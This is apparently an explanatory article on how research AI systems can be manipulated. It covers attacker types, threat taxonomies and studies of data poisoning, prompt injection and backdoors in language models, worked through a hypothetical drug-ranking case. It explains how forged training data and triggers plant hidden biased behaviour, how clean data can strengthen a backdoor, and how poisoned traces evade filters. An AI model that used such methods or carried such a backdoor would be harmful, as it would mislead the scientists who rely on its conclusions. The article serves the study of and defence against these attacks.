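# Unauthorised manipulation of AI systems used in scientific research

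## Who can manipulate a research AI, and what they can change

A research AI is an AI system that reads literature, analyses data, proposes hypotheses or writes up findings for a scientist. Some do one of these jobs on request, while others, called research agents, choose their own steps and use tools such as search, code and databases. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in chemistry and biology that design experiments and control laboratory equipment, and names ChemCrow and Coscientist among recent systems. Commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research instead go through hundreds of web pages in minutes to tens of minutes and return a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often take such reports directly as research conclusions.

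Unauthorised manipulation happens when an attacker changes what a research AI concludes without having the right to do so. The attacker might alter the data a model learns from, the model itself, its instructions or the documents it finds. The system appears to work normally, but the scientist gets a plausible answer that the evidence does not support.

### From a question to a conclusion

In an invented case, a laboratory has a dozen candidate drugs for one disease and enough money to develop one of them. A chemist asks the laboratory's research agent to rank the candidates. The evidence favours compound A, which works at lower doses than its rivals and does less damage to liver cells. An attacker wants compound B ranked first, perhaps because they own the rights to it.

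The chemist's request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks. The harness places a system prompt above the request. This prompt contains standing instructions that the chemist may never see, such as which databases to prefer and how much weight to give animal studies. The harness may also add notes from memory, a store of text that the agent kept from earlier sessions. A note might record, for example, that a certain toxicity assay gave unreliable results in March. The model receives all of this as a single stretch of text.

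The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns that text into output. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, describes them as the product of training on massive datasets. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one records that A ranks above B, so a chemist would learn nothing about the ranking by opening the file that contains them.

The laboratory may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as the laboratory's own assay results. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, usually a type called LoRA. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can share as a separate file. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for that block consists of two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096,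 whose product is added to the original weights. Together the matrices hold 65,536 numbers, less than half a percent of the number in the block, but they can still change how the model answers.

Luo and colleagues divide the agent's work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. In planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones (how potent each compound is, how toxic, and how hard to make) and writes search queries. In retrieval, it fetches papers, web pages and data. In evidence integration, it decides which of the fetched claims to accept, and then it writes the report. The stages repeat, and an agent may search tens or hundreds of times in one session. What it has already read shapes the next query, so an early document that emphasises compound B can lead it to search more for B. Luo and colleagues separate retrieval from integration because fetching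 the wrong content and accepting the wrong claims are different failures. For example, the agent could find every honest paper on compound A and still discount them all.

Manipulation at almost any stage can therefore move B above A in the ranking. Forged assay results in the training data, one extra line in the system prompt, a false note in memory or a fabricated paper could each do it. In every case, the chemist would see much the same fluent ranking.

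### What counts as manipulation

A change is manipulation if it alters how evidence becomes a conclusion and the person who makes it lacks the authority to do so.

Authorised fine-tuning is not manipulation, even if it produces a bad result. If a laboratory's data team trains the model on ten years of in-house assays and its rankings get worse, the team has made an error.

Language models make up references, misread tables and miss papers without anyone interfering. Luo and colleagues include these failures as level C0 in a scale of attackers that runs up to C6, because they do the same harm as attacks and some of the same defences work against both. Whether a failure is error or manipulation depends on who did what, which the finished text rarely shows. For example, Luo and colleagues note that when a citation will not open, a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the model invented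 the source, someone deleted the page, or the site showed the agent something it does not show to people.

A user's own misuse also does not count as unauthorised manipulation. If a chemist with a stake in compound B tells the agent to leave the toxicity data out of its ranking, that may well be research misconduct, but the agent followed the person entitled to instruct it. The chemist would be manipulating the agent if they edited the laboratory's shared system prompt without permission so that every colleague's ranking favoured B.

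The last exclusion is theft, because a thief who only copies a model leaves the laboratory's ranking unchanged, with A on top. The danger of theft lies in what the thief does with the copy, whereas manipulation harms the people who go on using the original. Usage varies, however, and RAND's *Model Manipulation* covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals" a trained model. That grouping makes some sense, since a break-in that allows someone to copy the weights may also allow them to overwrite the originals.

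Whether a change is authorised depends on the change itself as well as on who makes it. A supplier's contract to update the model every month does not cover an update that favours a client's compound. Similarly, everyone's freedom to publish web pages does not include a right to forge data for a laboratory's agent to find.

Promotion is harder to classify. The maker of compound B might publish only true statements about it, arranged so that research agents find them easily and rank B higher. Luo and colleagues class this sort of optimisation as an attack on ranking. They also cite an experiment in which entirely true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It is much less clear that such promotion is unauthorised, because companies have always been free to advertise true things about their products. Deception, such as inventing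 corroboration or showing agents one text and people another, seems the most workable criterion, though plenty of promotional material will be borderline.

### Four kinds of attacker

Outside authors have the least access. They control a paper, dataset, web page or forum comment that the agent must find. Luo and colleagues distinguish people who can publish their own pages (C1) from people who can edit popular pages that belong to someone else (C2). The second group is in a stronger position because agents already retrieve those pages often. In realistic cases, neither group knows the chemist's exact question or which model and prompts the laboratory uses. An outside author can plant text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection) or publish a falsified dataset for agents to retrieve and analyse (indirect data poisoning).

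A supplier provides the model, an adapter, a dataset or a tool, and the laboratory itself installs the altered component. An altered model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. It makes little difference to the laboratory whether the supplier is dishonest or has itself been broken into. The survey by Luo and colleagues is a good guide to what outside authors can do but covers suppliers very little. Its highest level, C6, is reserved for attackers who control search services, web crawlers, tool servers or sub-agents, and none of the 34 primary studies it coded deals with such an attacker. Poisoned training data and backdoored weights are outside its scope.

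An intruder can break in through stolen credentials, misconfigured systems or weak isolation, according to RAND. The intruder can then change whatever the stolen account can write to, which may be a single prompt file or the whole model store.

Insiders already have accounts and know how the laboratory works, including which compounds are candidates. They are also authorised to make some changes, which makes their unauthorised changes harder to spot.

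| Attacker | What they can reach | How B might overtake A | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author of a source | Papers, datasets, web pages and comments that the agent may retrieve | A forged study reports that A damages the liver | As long as the agent keeps finding the source; longer if the agent saves the claim to memory or a developer trains a model on it |
| Supplier of a model or dataset | Weights, adapters and training data; sometimes search and other tools | An adapter sold for chemistry work favours B | Until the laboratory replaces the component; models built on it may keep the fault |
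| Intruder | Anything the stolen account can write to, such as the system prompt, memory, harness or stored data, and perhaps the weights | A new line in the system prompt discounts the evidence for A | Until someone restores the altered part; locking the intruder out does not undo the change |
| Insider | The same parts through a normal account, and sometimes the logs and approvals | A staff member swaps assay records before the next fine-tuning | Until a colleague compares the system with a trusted record; the insider can also repeat the change |

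How far a change spreads matters as much as how long it lasts. A forged page affects only the questions that lead an agent to it, whereas altered weights are carried into every copy made of the model. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sorted 31 classes of weakness in generative AI by the component where each arises. They judged training data the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can leave a persistent weakness that carries over into later deployments. They also called retrieval systems and the model's context window (the text it works from at a given moment) major points of exposure, and found that many of the weaknesses can be only partly patched. Suppliers and insiders can do more lasting damage than outside authors, though outside authors have an easier way in.

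### Three classifications compared

RAND sorts attacks by what the attacker does to the system. Its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for developers and policy staff working with any type of AI system, takes its list of threats from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) lists the six threats as input manipulation, data poisoning, model tampering, inversion, data extraction and model extraction. The first three cover most of the ways to get compound B ranked first, while the last three concern what an attacker can get out of a system.

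RAND also scores each attack, and rates model manipulation "moderate" for difficulty and "high" for consequence. RAND elsewhere treats deep access to a model, "e.g., weights", as a mark of high difficulty, but it attributes the lower score here to the growth of open model repositories and weak controls on provenance, the record of where a model came from and who changed it. An attacker who uploads an altered model for others to download does not have to break into anything, so the "moderate" score fits a supplier better than an intruder who has to get past a well-defended laboratory's controls.

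Tang and colleagues sort risks by the user's intent, by scientific domain and by what is harmed (the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy). Their main concern is an agent that does something dangerous, such as releasing a toxic gas. They treat the user as either malicious or pursuing a legitimate aim that goes wrong. The chemist in the example is honest and someone else is hostile, so the case fits neither category. Their division of an agent into five modules is more useful here because it helps to locate a change, though it does not help much to identify who made it. The modules are the language model, planning, action, external tools, and memory and knowledge. They list unreliable research sources as a vulnerability of the memory and knowledge module. When discussing information risks, they also cite work in which malicious machine-written medical papers poisoned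 a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, is the closest fit to the example. It groups threats by when they arise. Four categories arise while a model is in use: manipulation of the scientific narrative, breaches of confidentiality, evasion of ethical limits and disruption of computing resources. The other four arise during training: corrupted experimental data, embedded bias, distorted literature retrieval and manipulation of the research pipeline. The paper's example of embedded bias is almost exactly the A and B case, with a trigger that makes a drug-discovery model promote a competitor's molecules or ignore a promising compound.

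Their dividing line is inconsistent in places, though. Distorted retrieval is listed among the training-time attacks, yet an agent can read a forged paper during a session without undergoing any training. The narrative category includes both deliberate attacks and a model's own hallucinations, which the definition above counts as ordinary error. None of the eight headings clearly covers an intruder who edits the system prompt. RAND's page on model manipulation does, since it includes changes to a model's "configuration" and "execution environment". Leaving theft aside, RAND's scheme is the most practical of the three for working out which part of a research AI someone has changed. The Argonne scheme better shows what the result would look like to a scientist.

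### Whether tests for science exist

Chaturvedi and colleagues also surveyed the available tests, and in March 2026 they reported a "near-total absence" of formal benchmarks for data poisoning and backdoors in scientific or biomedical fields. A benchmark here is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can measure an attack or a defence. They found benchmarks for language models in general, but no established one for poisoned retrieval in biomedicine. However, they counted one medical poisoning study in *Nature Medicine* as a "de facto benchmark".

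The finding is already out of date for medicine. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026) tested five models that handle both images and text on four types of medical task. With clean reference material, GPT-4o's average accuracy in classifying images from one tissue collection was 93.3%. With poisoned material, it fell to 78.4% or 70.6%, depending on the retrieval system.

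In October Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) released a dataset much closer to what the Argonne group had asked for, described in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*. They took multiple-choice medical questions and used a language model to write a misleading passage of evidence (such as an outdated guideline or a reversed drug warning) or a flawed chain of reasoning for each. Three AI judges voted on whether each item was subtle but wrong, and human medical auditors, working blind, judged 93.9% of the accepted items plausible and supportive of a wrong answer. The main evidence set has 2,400 items and the main reasoning set 1,503. In models with no defence, poisoned evidence cut accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3%, and poisoned reasoning cut it from 86.2% to 59.1%. These results show that the models are vulnerable, but they don't predict how often B would beat A, because the tests are exam questions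 with one short passage attached, whereas an agent that ranks drug candidates reads many sources and can look for more.

There is less research on fields outside medicine. In July, *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) put falsified datasets online for three current research agents to find, across five topics and 90 experimental conditions. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) tests backdoors in chemistry using altered molecules that must pass chemical validity checks. However, its main target is a small two-layer network that takes molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, which is very different from a language model that reads papers and writes reports.

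Some science benchmarks test how AI handles hazardous work rather than whether someone has manipulated it. *SciTrace* (2026) uses SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks with laboratory tools across six fields. It covers four types of risk: intentional malice, concealed harm, unintentional consequences and dangerous sequences of tool use. An agent could score perfectly on these tasks even if someone else's adapter biased its drug rankings. *PoisonForge* (2026) does measure targeted poisoning of language models, including whether the planted behaviour also appears in unrelated tasks, but it is a general benchmark that isn't specific to science.

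The March finding no longer holds for poisoned retrieval in medicine, and *Distributed Denial of Science* begins to address falsified research data. The finding still looks right for backdoors in the language models that scientists use as research AIs, because none of these newer tests measures how often a backdoored model would rank compound B above compound A.

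## Poisoned training and fine-tuning data

Data poisoning means putting false or crafted examples into the data that a model trains on. The attacker does not need access to the model, because the developer trains it on the poisoned data. The evidence comes from related cases, such as medical advice, a false idea in organic chemistry, insecure code and a model that starts producing gibberish, and not from drug rankings.

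### How a false example moves the weights

A training example pairs some text with the text that should follow it. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in huge collections of web pages, books and papers from the tokens before it. In fine-tuning, an example is usually a request with a finished answer. In both stages, the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the text in the dataset, whether that text is true or false.

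For a dataset with $n_c$ clean examples and $n_p$ poisoned ones, the program tries to make this quantity, the training loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_c+n_p}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{n_p}\ell_\theta(x'_j,y'_j)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first sum runs over the clean examples, each with a request $x_i$ and an honest answer $y_i$. The second runs over the attacker's requests $x'_j$ and answers $y'_j$. The term $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the loss on one example, $-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after request $x$. The loss is close to zero when this probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The fraction in front turns the total into an average. The program calculates both sums in the same way because it has no record of which examples are false.

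It then takes a small step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

If the model currently gives A an 80% chance of being the better compound and B 20%, a genuine example with the answer A has a loss of $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22, and a forged one with the answer B has a loss of $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. In a choice between two answers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between their scores has a size of one minus the probability of the example's answer, which is 0.8 for the forged example and 0.2 for the genuine one. One forged assay report therefore cancels about four genuine ones at the start, and this ratio falls as the probability of B rises. The model uses the same weights for many other questions, so it may also come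 to favour B when the question is worded in ways that no training example used.

### General shifts and backdoors

Suppose 1,000 training examples compare A with B in similar wording, and 900 honest ones favour A while 100 forged ones favour B. The model cannot fit them all, so its loss is lowest when it gives B a probability of 0.1, the forged share. An agent that reports its most likely answer still ranks A first, and the attacker would have to forge more than 500 of the 1,000 examples to reverse the ranking. The forgeries shift every relevant answer, by an amount that depends on how many honest examples address the same question.

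A backdoor keeps the honest examples from counteracting the forged ones. If all 100 forgeries mention a certain project name and none of the 900 honest examples does, the model can fit the whole dataset by answering B when the name appears and A when it doesn't. The forgeries, a tenth of the data, then determine the answer to every prompt that contains this trigger. Real training is more complicated, and a model may fail to learn the feature that separates the two groups, but the arithmetic explains much of what the experiments found.

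It also explains why backdoors are harder to notice. A chemist who already knows that A is better could catch a general shift with one ordinary question. Souly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor. They cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

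### The NIH study of medical advice

The most detailed medical experiment comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the University of Maryland. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. They condensed the notes with GPT-4 from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696, then used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

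The models had to say whether each patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, give a short diagnosis with a drug, and list the tests needed. The attacks were designed to make the models discourage vaccination, add a dangerous pair of drugs (ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin), and order unnecessary scans.

In the prompt arm, the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and added a malicious instruction hidden from the user, as a third party might when building a medical assistant on someone else's model. In the fine-tuning arm, they trained the models on the false answers from the prompt arm, so that the models would give similar answers without the instruction. They also fine-tuned each model on clean answers to the same notes, to separate the effect of the poison from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

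| GPT-4o's answer | Original model | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 88.06% | 6.47% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
| Recommends the dangerous drug pair | 1.00% | 61.19% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| Orders an ultrasound | 43.28% | 93.53% | 49.50% | 97.01% |
| Orders a CT scan | 64.18% | 90.05% | 75.00% | 92.04% |
| Orders an X-ray | 60.20% | 89.55% | 71.50% | 98.01% |
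| Orders an MRI scan | 29.85% | 93.53% | 45.50% | 97.01% |

Clean fine-tuning also raised vaccine recommendations, from 88.06% to 99.50%, so the poison's effect is more fairly measured as the fall from 99.50% to 20.40%. Comparison with the clean fine-tuned version matters even more for Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. Before any attack, it recommended the vaccine for only 7.96% of patients. Clean fine-tuning raised that to 86.57%, while poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.49%. Anyone who compared only the original and poisoned versions would have concluded that the poison had very little effect.

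Both attacks worked on nearly every model. The main exception was PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model that was bad at following instructions of any kind. The malicious prompt raised its dangerous drug recommendations only from 2.50% to 11.44%, whereas poisoned fine-tuning raised them to 74.13%. The attacks also worked on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, although the prompt alone was less effective at making GPT-4 discourage vaccination. The researchers had written that prompt for patients still in hospital, and many of the published cases had already ended.

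The fine-tuning data contained no trigger, so the study measured a general shift in the models' behaviour. The effect grew with the poisoned share of the data, as expected from the loss. It levelled off at around 75% poisoned data for CT scans and X-rays but kept rising for vaccines and ultrasounds. Newer models were no more robust. Llama-3.3 70B was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4. All of these models are now old, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would fare.

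### What gave the poisoned medical models away

General medical exams did not reveal the poisoning. Yang and colleagues gave the clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o three standard sets of medical questions and judged their scores to be at the same level, which is roughly right. On one set, MedQA, the model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 78.87% against 81.93% for its clean counterpart, and the model with poisoned advice on scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart. On PubMedQA, the model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.20% against 67.70% for its clean counterpart. That gap is about three times the standard error of the difference, so the poison may have had some side effects. A laboratory that saw the 61.20% without the clean model's score would have no reason to suspect an attack.

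The weights were a better clue. In Llama-3.3 70B, the team compared the largest absolute weights in adapters trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples. These values were larger in adapters trained on more poisoned data, particularly in one of the two matrices that make up each adapter block. This fits the arithmetic above, since an example that contradicts the model changes the weights more. It also suggests a weakness in the method, because honest data that teaches a model something new and surprising might enlarge the weights too. Yang and colleagues also note that a single model's weights mean little without a baseline.

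They also tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the adapter's weights, replacing each weight $x$ with $x(1-\alpha e^{-x})$ for a small constant $\alpha$. In the best case, the attack's success rate on X-rays fell from 100% to 72%. It changed less on other tasks. The 28-point fall is surprising because the formula shrinks weights near zero by less than 2%, even at the largest $\alpha$ they tried. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

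Another check was to have GPT-4o paraphrase each request before the suspect model received it. If a small change of wording alters the medical advice, the model may have been manipulated. Paraphrasing lowered the average success rate of poisoned fine-tuning by 42.65% for GPT-4o but only 16.87% for Llama-3.3 70B. For the malicious prompt, the reductions were 33.37% and 5.65%, respectively. When the poisoned training data itself contained paraphrases, the reduction for poisoned fine-tuning fell to 10.46% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama. The check is easy to run, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model has not been manipulated.

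When GPT-4 was asked to tell altered answers from clean ones by reading them, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would get about half of an even mix right, so the figure is probably the share of altered answers that GPT-4 caught. Each false recommendation came with a plausible medical reason, such as a chronic illness that might make vaccination risky. That reason would be sound for some patients, so the pattern was visible only across many of them. Likewise, a single report that ranks B higher might be a fair reading of the evidence, and the chemist would need a series of rankings to see the bias.

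### Poison in pretraining data

Fine-tuning data often comes from one supplier, who can forge as much of it as they like, whereas an outside author controls only a tiny part of the pretraining data, which comes largely from the open web.

Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in a *Nature Medicine* study, which Chaturvedi and colleagues counted as a de facto benchmark. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Screening the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, so the attack requires more than one or two pages, though it is small relative to the web.

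A joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly and colleagues) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), however much clean text they were trained on. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

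The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, not a false scientific conclusion. According to Anthropic, an attack counted as successful if the model's output became close to random after a keyword and stayed normal otherwise. The researchers measured randomness by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when the tokens are improbable. Gibberish was convenient to study because they could measure it throughout pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code often can't be measured reliably until the model is fine-tuned to write code.

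A backdoor that ranks B above A would have to produce a fluent, well-argued report with ordinary perplexity and overcome whatever the model had learned about the two compounds elsewhere. The 250-document result shows that a model can learn a rare trigger from a tiny share of its data, but it doesn't show that 250 forged papers would be enough to promote a drug. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the same pattern would hold for more complex behaviour, according to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a digest of press coverage.

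The same digest reports that 50 to 100 further examples pairing the trigger with normal behaviour made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed it. The researchers could write those examples because they had chosen the trigger, which a laboratory that suspects its model has a backdoor wouldn't know.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it.

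Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on these lists. (Earlier work had shown that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated output, an effect called subliminal learning.) The student never answered ordinary questions in German when trained on these 5,000 lists alone. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With both sets, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

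Extra training time does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many lists produced at most 4.0%.

Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the German could be linked to either. The task takes up most of each example and the name is a single word, so training links the German more easily to the task. The German then never appears in response to ordinary questions, because they don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves only the name to account for it.

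For example, a supplier might sell a fine-tuning set of short tables ranking compounds, in which the poisoned tables all mention a certain project name and put compound B above compound A. If the laboratory trained the model only on the poisoned tables, it could learn that B comes first in ranking tables. It would then put B first in a table whether or not the project name appeared, which might well make a chemist suspicious. It could still put A first in a written literature review, even one that mentioned the project, because it had linked B with tables.

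Adding thousands of honest tables that don't mention the project and put A first changes what the model learns. If the table format has weight $w_1$ and the project name has weight $w_2$, with 1 standing for "B first" and 0 for "A first", the poisoned tables require $w_1+w_2=1$, which many pairs of values satisfy. The honest tables require $w_1=0$, so $w_2$ must be 1. The model has now learned to favour B when the project is named, and it can carry that rule over to the literature review. Tables for everyone else look normal again. Nobody has run this experiment on drug rankings, but it has the same structure as the one with German.

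Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a regression model. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows on ordinary questions with the trigger is

$$T=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are again the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. (They call the share $L$; it is $T$ here because $L$ already stands for the loss.) The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, and $c$ is much larger because the trigger is such a small part of each example. The value $q$ runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that matches it except for the trigger. With their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give $T=0.03$. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples gives 0.63, and adding 100,000 gives 0.76. If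 the clean data is unrelated, $T$ stays at 0.03 however much of it there is.

Other experiments support the main predictions. The German disappeared in all nine settings when the researchers removed the names from every example. It also disappeared when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. After training, the classifier gave the label 7 to 9.8% of images of other digits with the patch. This rose to 60.5% when the researchers added clean copies of the digits 0 to 4.

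The model does not explain why another small language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The researchers created all the poisoned data themselves, worked mostly with adapters on two small language models, and did not test pretraining.

Even so, the result matters for anyone who checks training data. A laboratory might train a test model on one suspicious batch, find nothing wrong and approve it. The same examples could create a backdoor once the laboratory mixed them with its own honest records. A more realistic test would train on the full mixture the laboratory intends to use, though the test would still have to include a question containing the trigger.

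### Correct answers with false reasoning

A laboratory could also check whether the answers in a dataset are correct. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that passes this check. It targets datasets of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models now write before they answer. Developers download these datasets to improve models' mathematical and scientific performance, and the most popular have tens of thousands of downloads a month.

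The researchers used s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with traces and answers. They altered the traces of ten organic chemistry problems and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. The altered traces contained the false idea that only benzene-like structures can have aromaticity, a type of chemical stability found in many ring-shaped molecules. Many other rings are aromatic, including nitrogen-containing ones that are common in drugs. After fine-tuning on all 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the error in 43.0% of its answers to new questions on the subject. It never made the error on unrelated topics, and the original model never made it on any topic.

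Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a false scientific conclusion. The topic itself triggers the error, so no special word is needed. A chemist who asked about aromaticity would get the error in ordinary use, but one who tested the model only on physics would not find it.

The poisoned model was also better at reasoning than the model it was trained from. In one version of the experiment, its score rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on a mathematics benchmark and from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores stayed about the same whatever the share of poisoned data, so the gain came from training on the reasoning dataset as a whole rather than from the ten altered traces. A developer who judged the dataset by its benchmark results would still conclude that it was good.

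Filters did badly at separating poisoned traces from clean ones. One looked for traces with high perplexity, but a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking at random. Another used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to score each trace for consistency. It caught 41% of the poisoned traces when the researchers had attached the false material to the end of a trace, but only 18% when a language model had blended it into the chemistry. In both cases, it also removed 14% of the clean traces.

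More training didn't reliably remove the behaviour either. In tests that used an advertisement instead of the chemistry error, further fine-tuning on clean reasoning data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model on preferences between good and bad mathematical reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 51% for that model, but its score on the mathematics benchmark fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

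### Why some attacks need ten examples and others need hundreds

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed how cheap a small attack can be. She first fine-tuned an open model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even after explicit instructions not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Digital Trends, which relays a report in *The Register*, puts the cost at under $100 and the time at about an hour, and says larger models were easier to compromise. The article does not name the model or give a success rate, so the test is good evidence that such an attack is cheap but weaker evidence of how often it works.

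Industry is also paying more attention to attacks on coding models. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers can use poisoned datasets and saved models to hijack coding agents. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but also that there is no reliable way to find out.

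The amounts of poison in these studies look contradictory at first.

| Study | Training stage | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | False medical advice with reasons | None | Effect grew with the share, levelling off near 75% on some tasks |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | Medical misinformation | None | 0.001% of tokens |
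| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | A keyword | About 250 documents |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers in German | A name | About 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fine-tuning on reasoning | False chemistry concept | A topic | 10 examples out of 1,000 |
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Fine-tuning | Insecure code | Not stated | 10 examples |

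Much of the difference comes from how many clean examples contradict the poison. In the NIH study, the clean and poisoned answers covered the same tasks and nothing in the requests distinguished them, so they contradicted each other directly and the poisoned share mattered. In the 250-document study, a keyword marked the poisoned text, so extra clean text didn't contradict it. Little contradicted the ten chemistry traces either, because the other 990 examples didn't discuss the target questions. This may also explain how Alber and colleagues got an effect without a trigger by poisoning only 0.001% of all tokens, which could be a sizeable part of the text on a narrow medical topic.

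The success rate also depends on the planted behaviour. *Thought-Transfer* gives the cleanest comparison because it kept the number of altered traces at ten. An advertisement for an invented chemistry textbook appeared in 79.0% of relevant answers, compared with 43.0% for the false idea about aromaticity. When the altered chemistry traces targeted questions about online privacy instead, an advertisement appeared in 69.0% and a false claim in 22.0%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept has to compete with correct information from pretraining, whereas an advertisement doesn't contradict it. Promoting B probably falls somewhere in between, because it would be easy to get B mentioned favourably but harder to get the model to explain away good evidence for A.

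How long the effects of poisoned data last depends partly on the stage of training at which the data is introduced. Later training can weaken a backdoor planted in pretraining, and the gibberish backdoor faded quickly when that training included the trigger. Fine-tuning usually comes near the end of training, and a laboratory may start using the model straight afterwards. Fine-tuning datasets are also smaller, so ten poisoned examples can make up 1% of the total.

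Larger models offer little protection against poisoning. The 250-document attack worked about equally well across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and *Thought-Transfer* became more effective as models grew from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

If the laboratory in the example fine-tunes on thousands of its own genuine comparisons of A and B, a few forged ones without a trigger would be unlikely to change the ranking. If it has only a handful, or buys data on a disease it has never studied, the forgeries could be most of what the model learns on the subject. A well-chosen trigger would remove much of the protection that genuine data provides, however much of it the laboratory has. An attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need to poison any data.

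## Altered weights and substituted model files

The methods for directly editing weights come from research on model editing, which developers use to correct outdated facts. These methods can change one association and leave most others alone, so the altered file is the same size as the original and has nearly the same benchmark scores.

### How to rewrite one association

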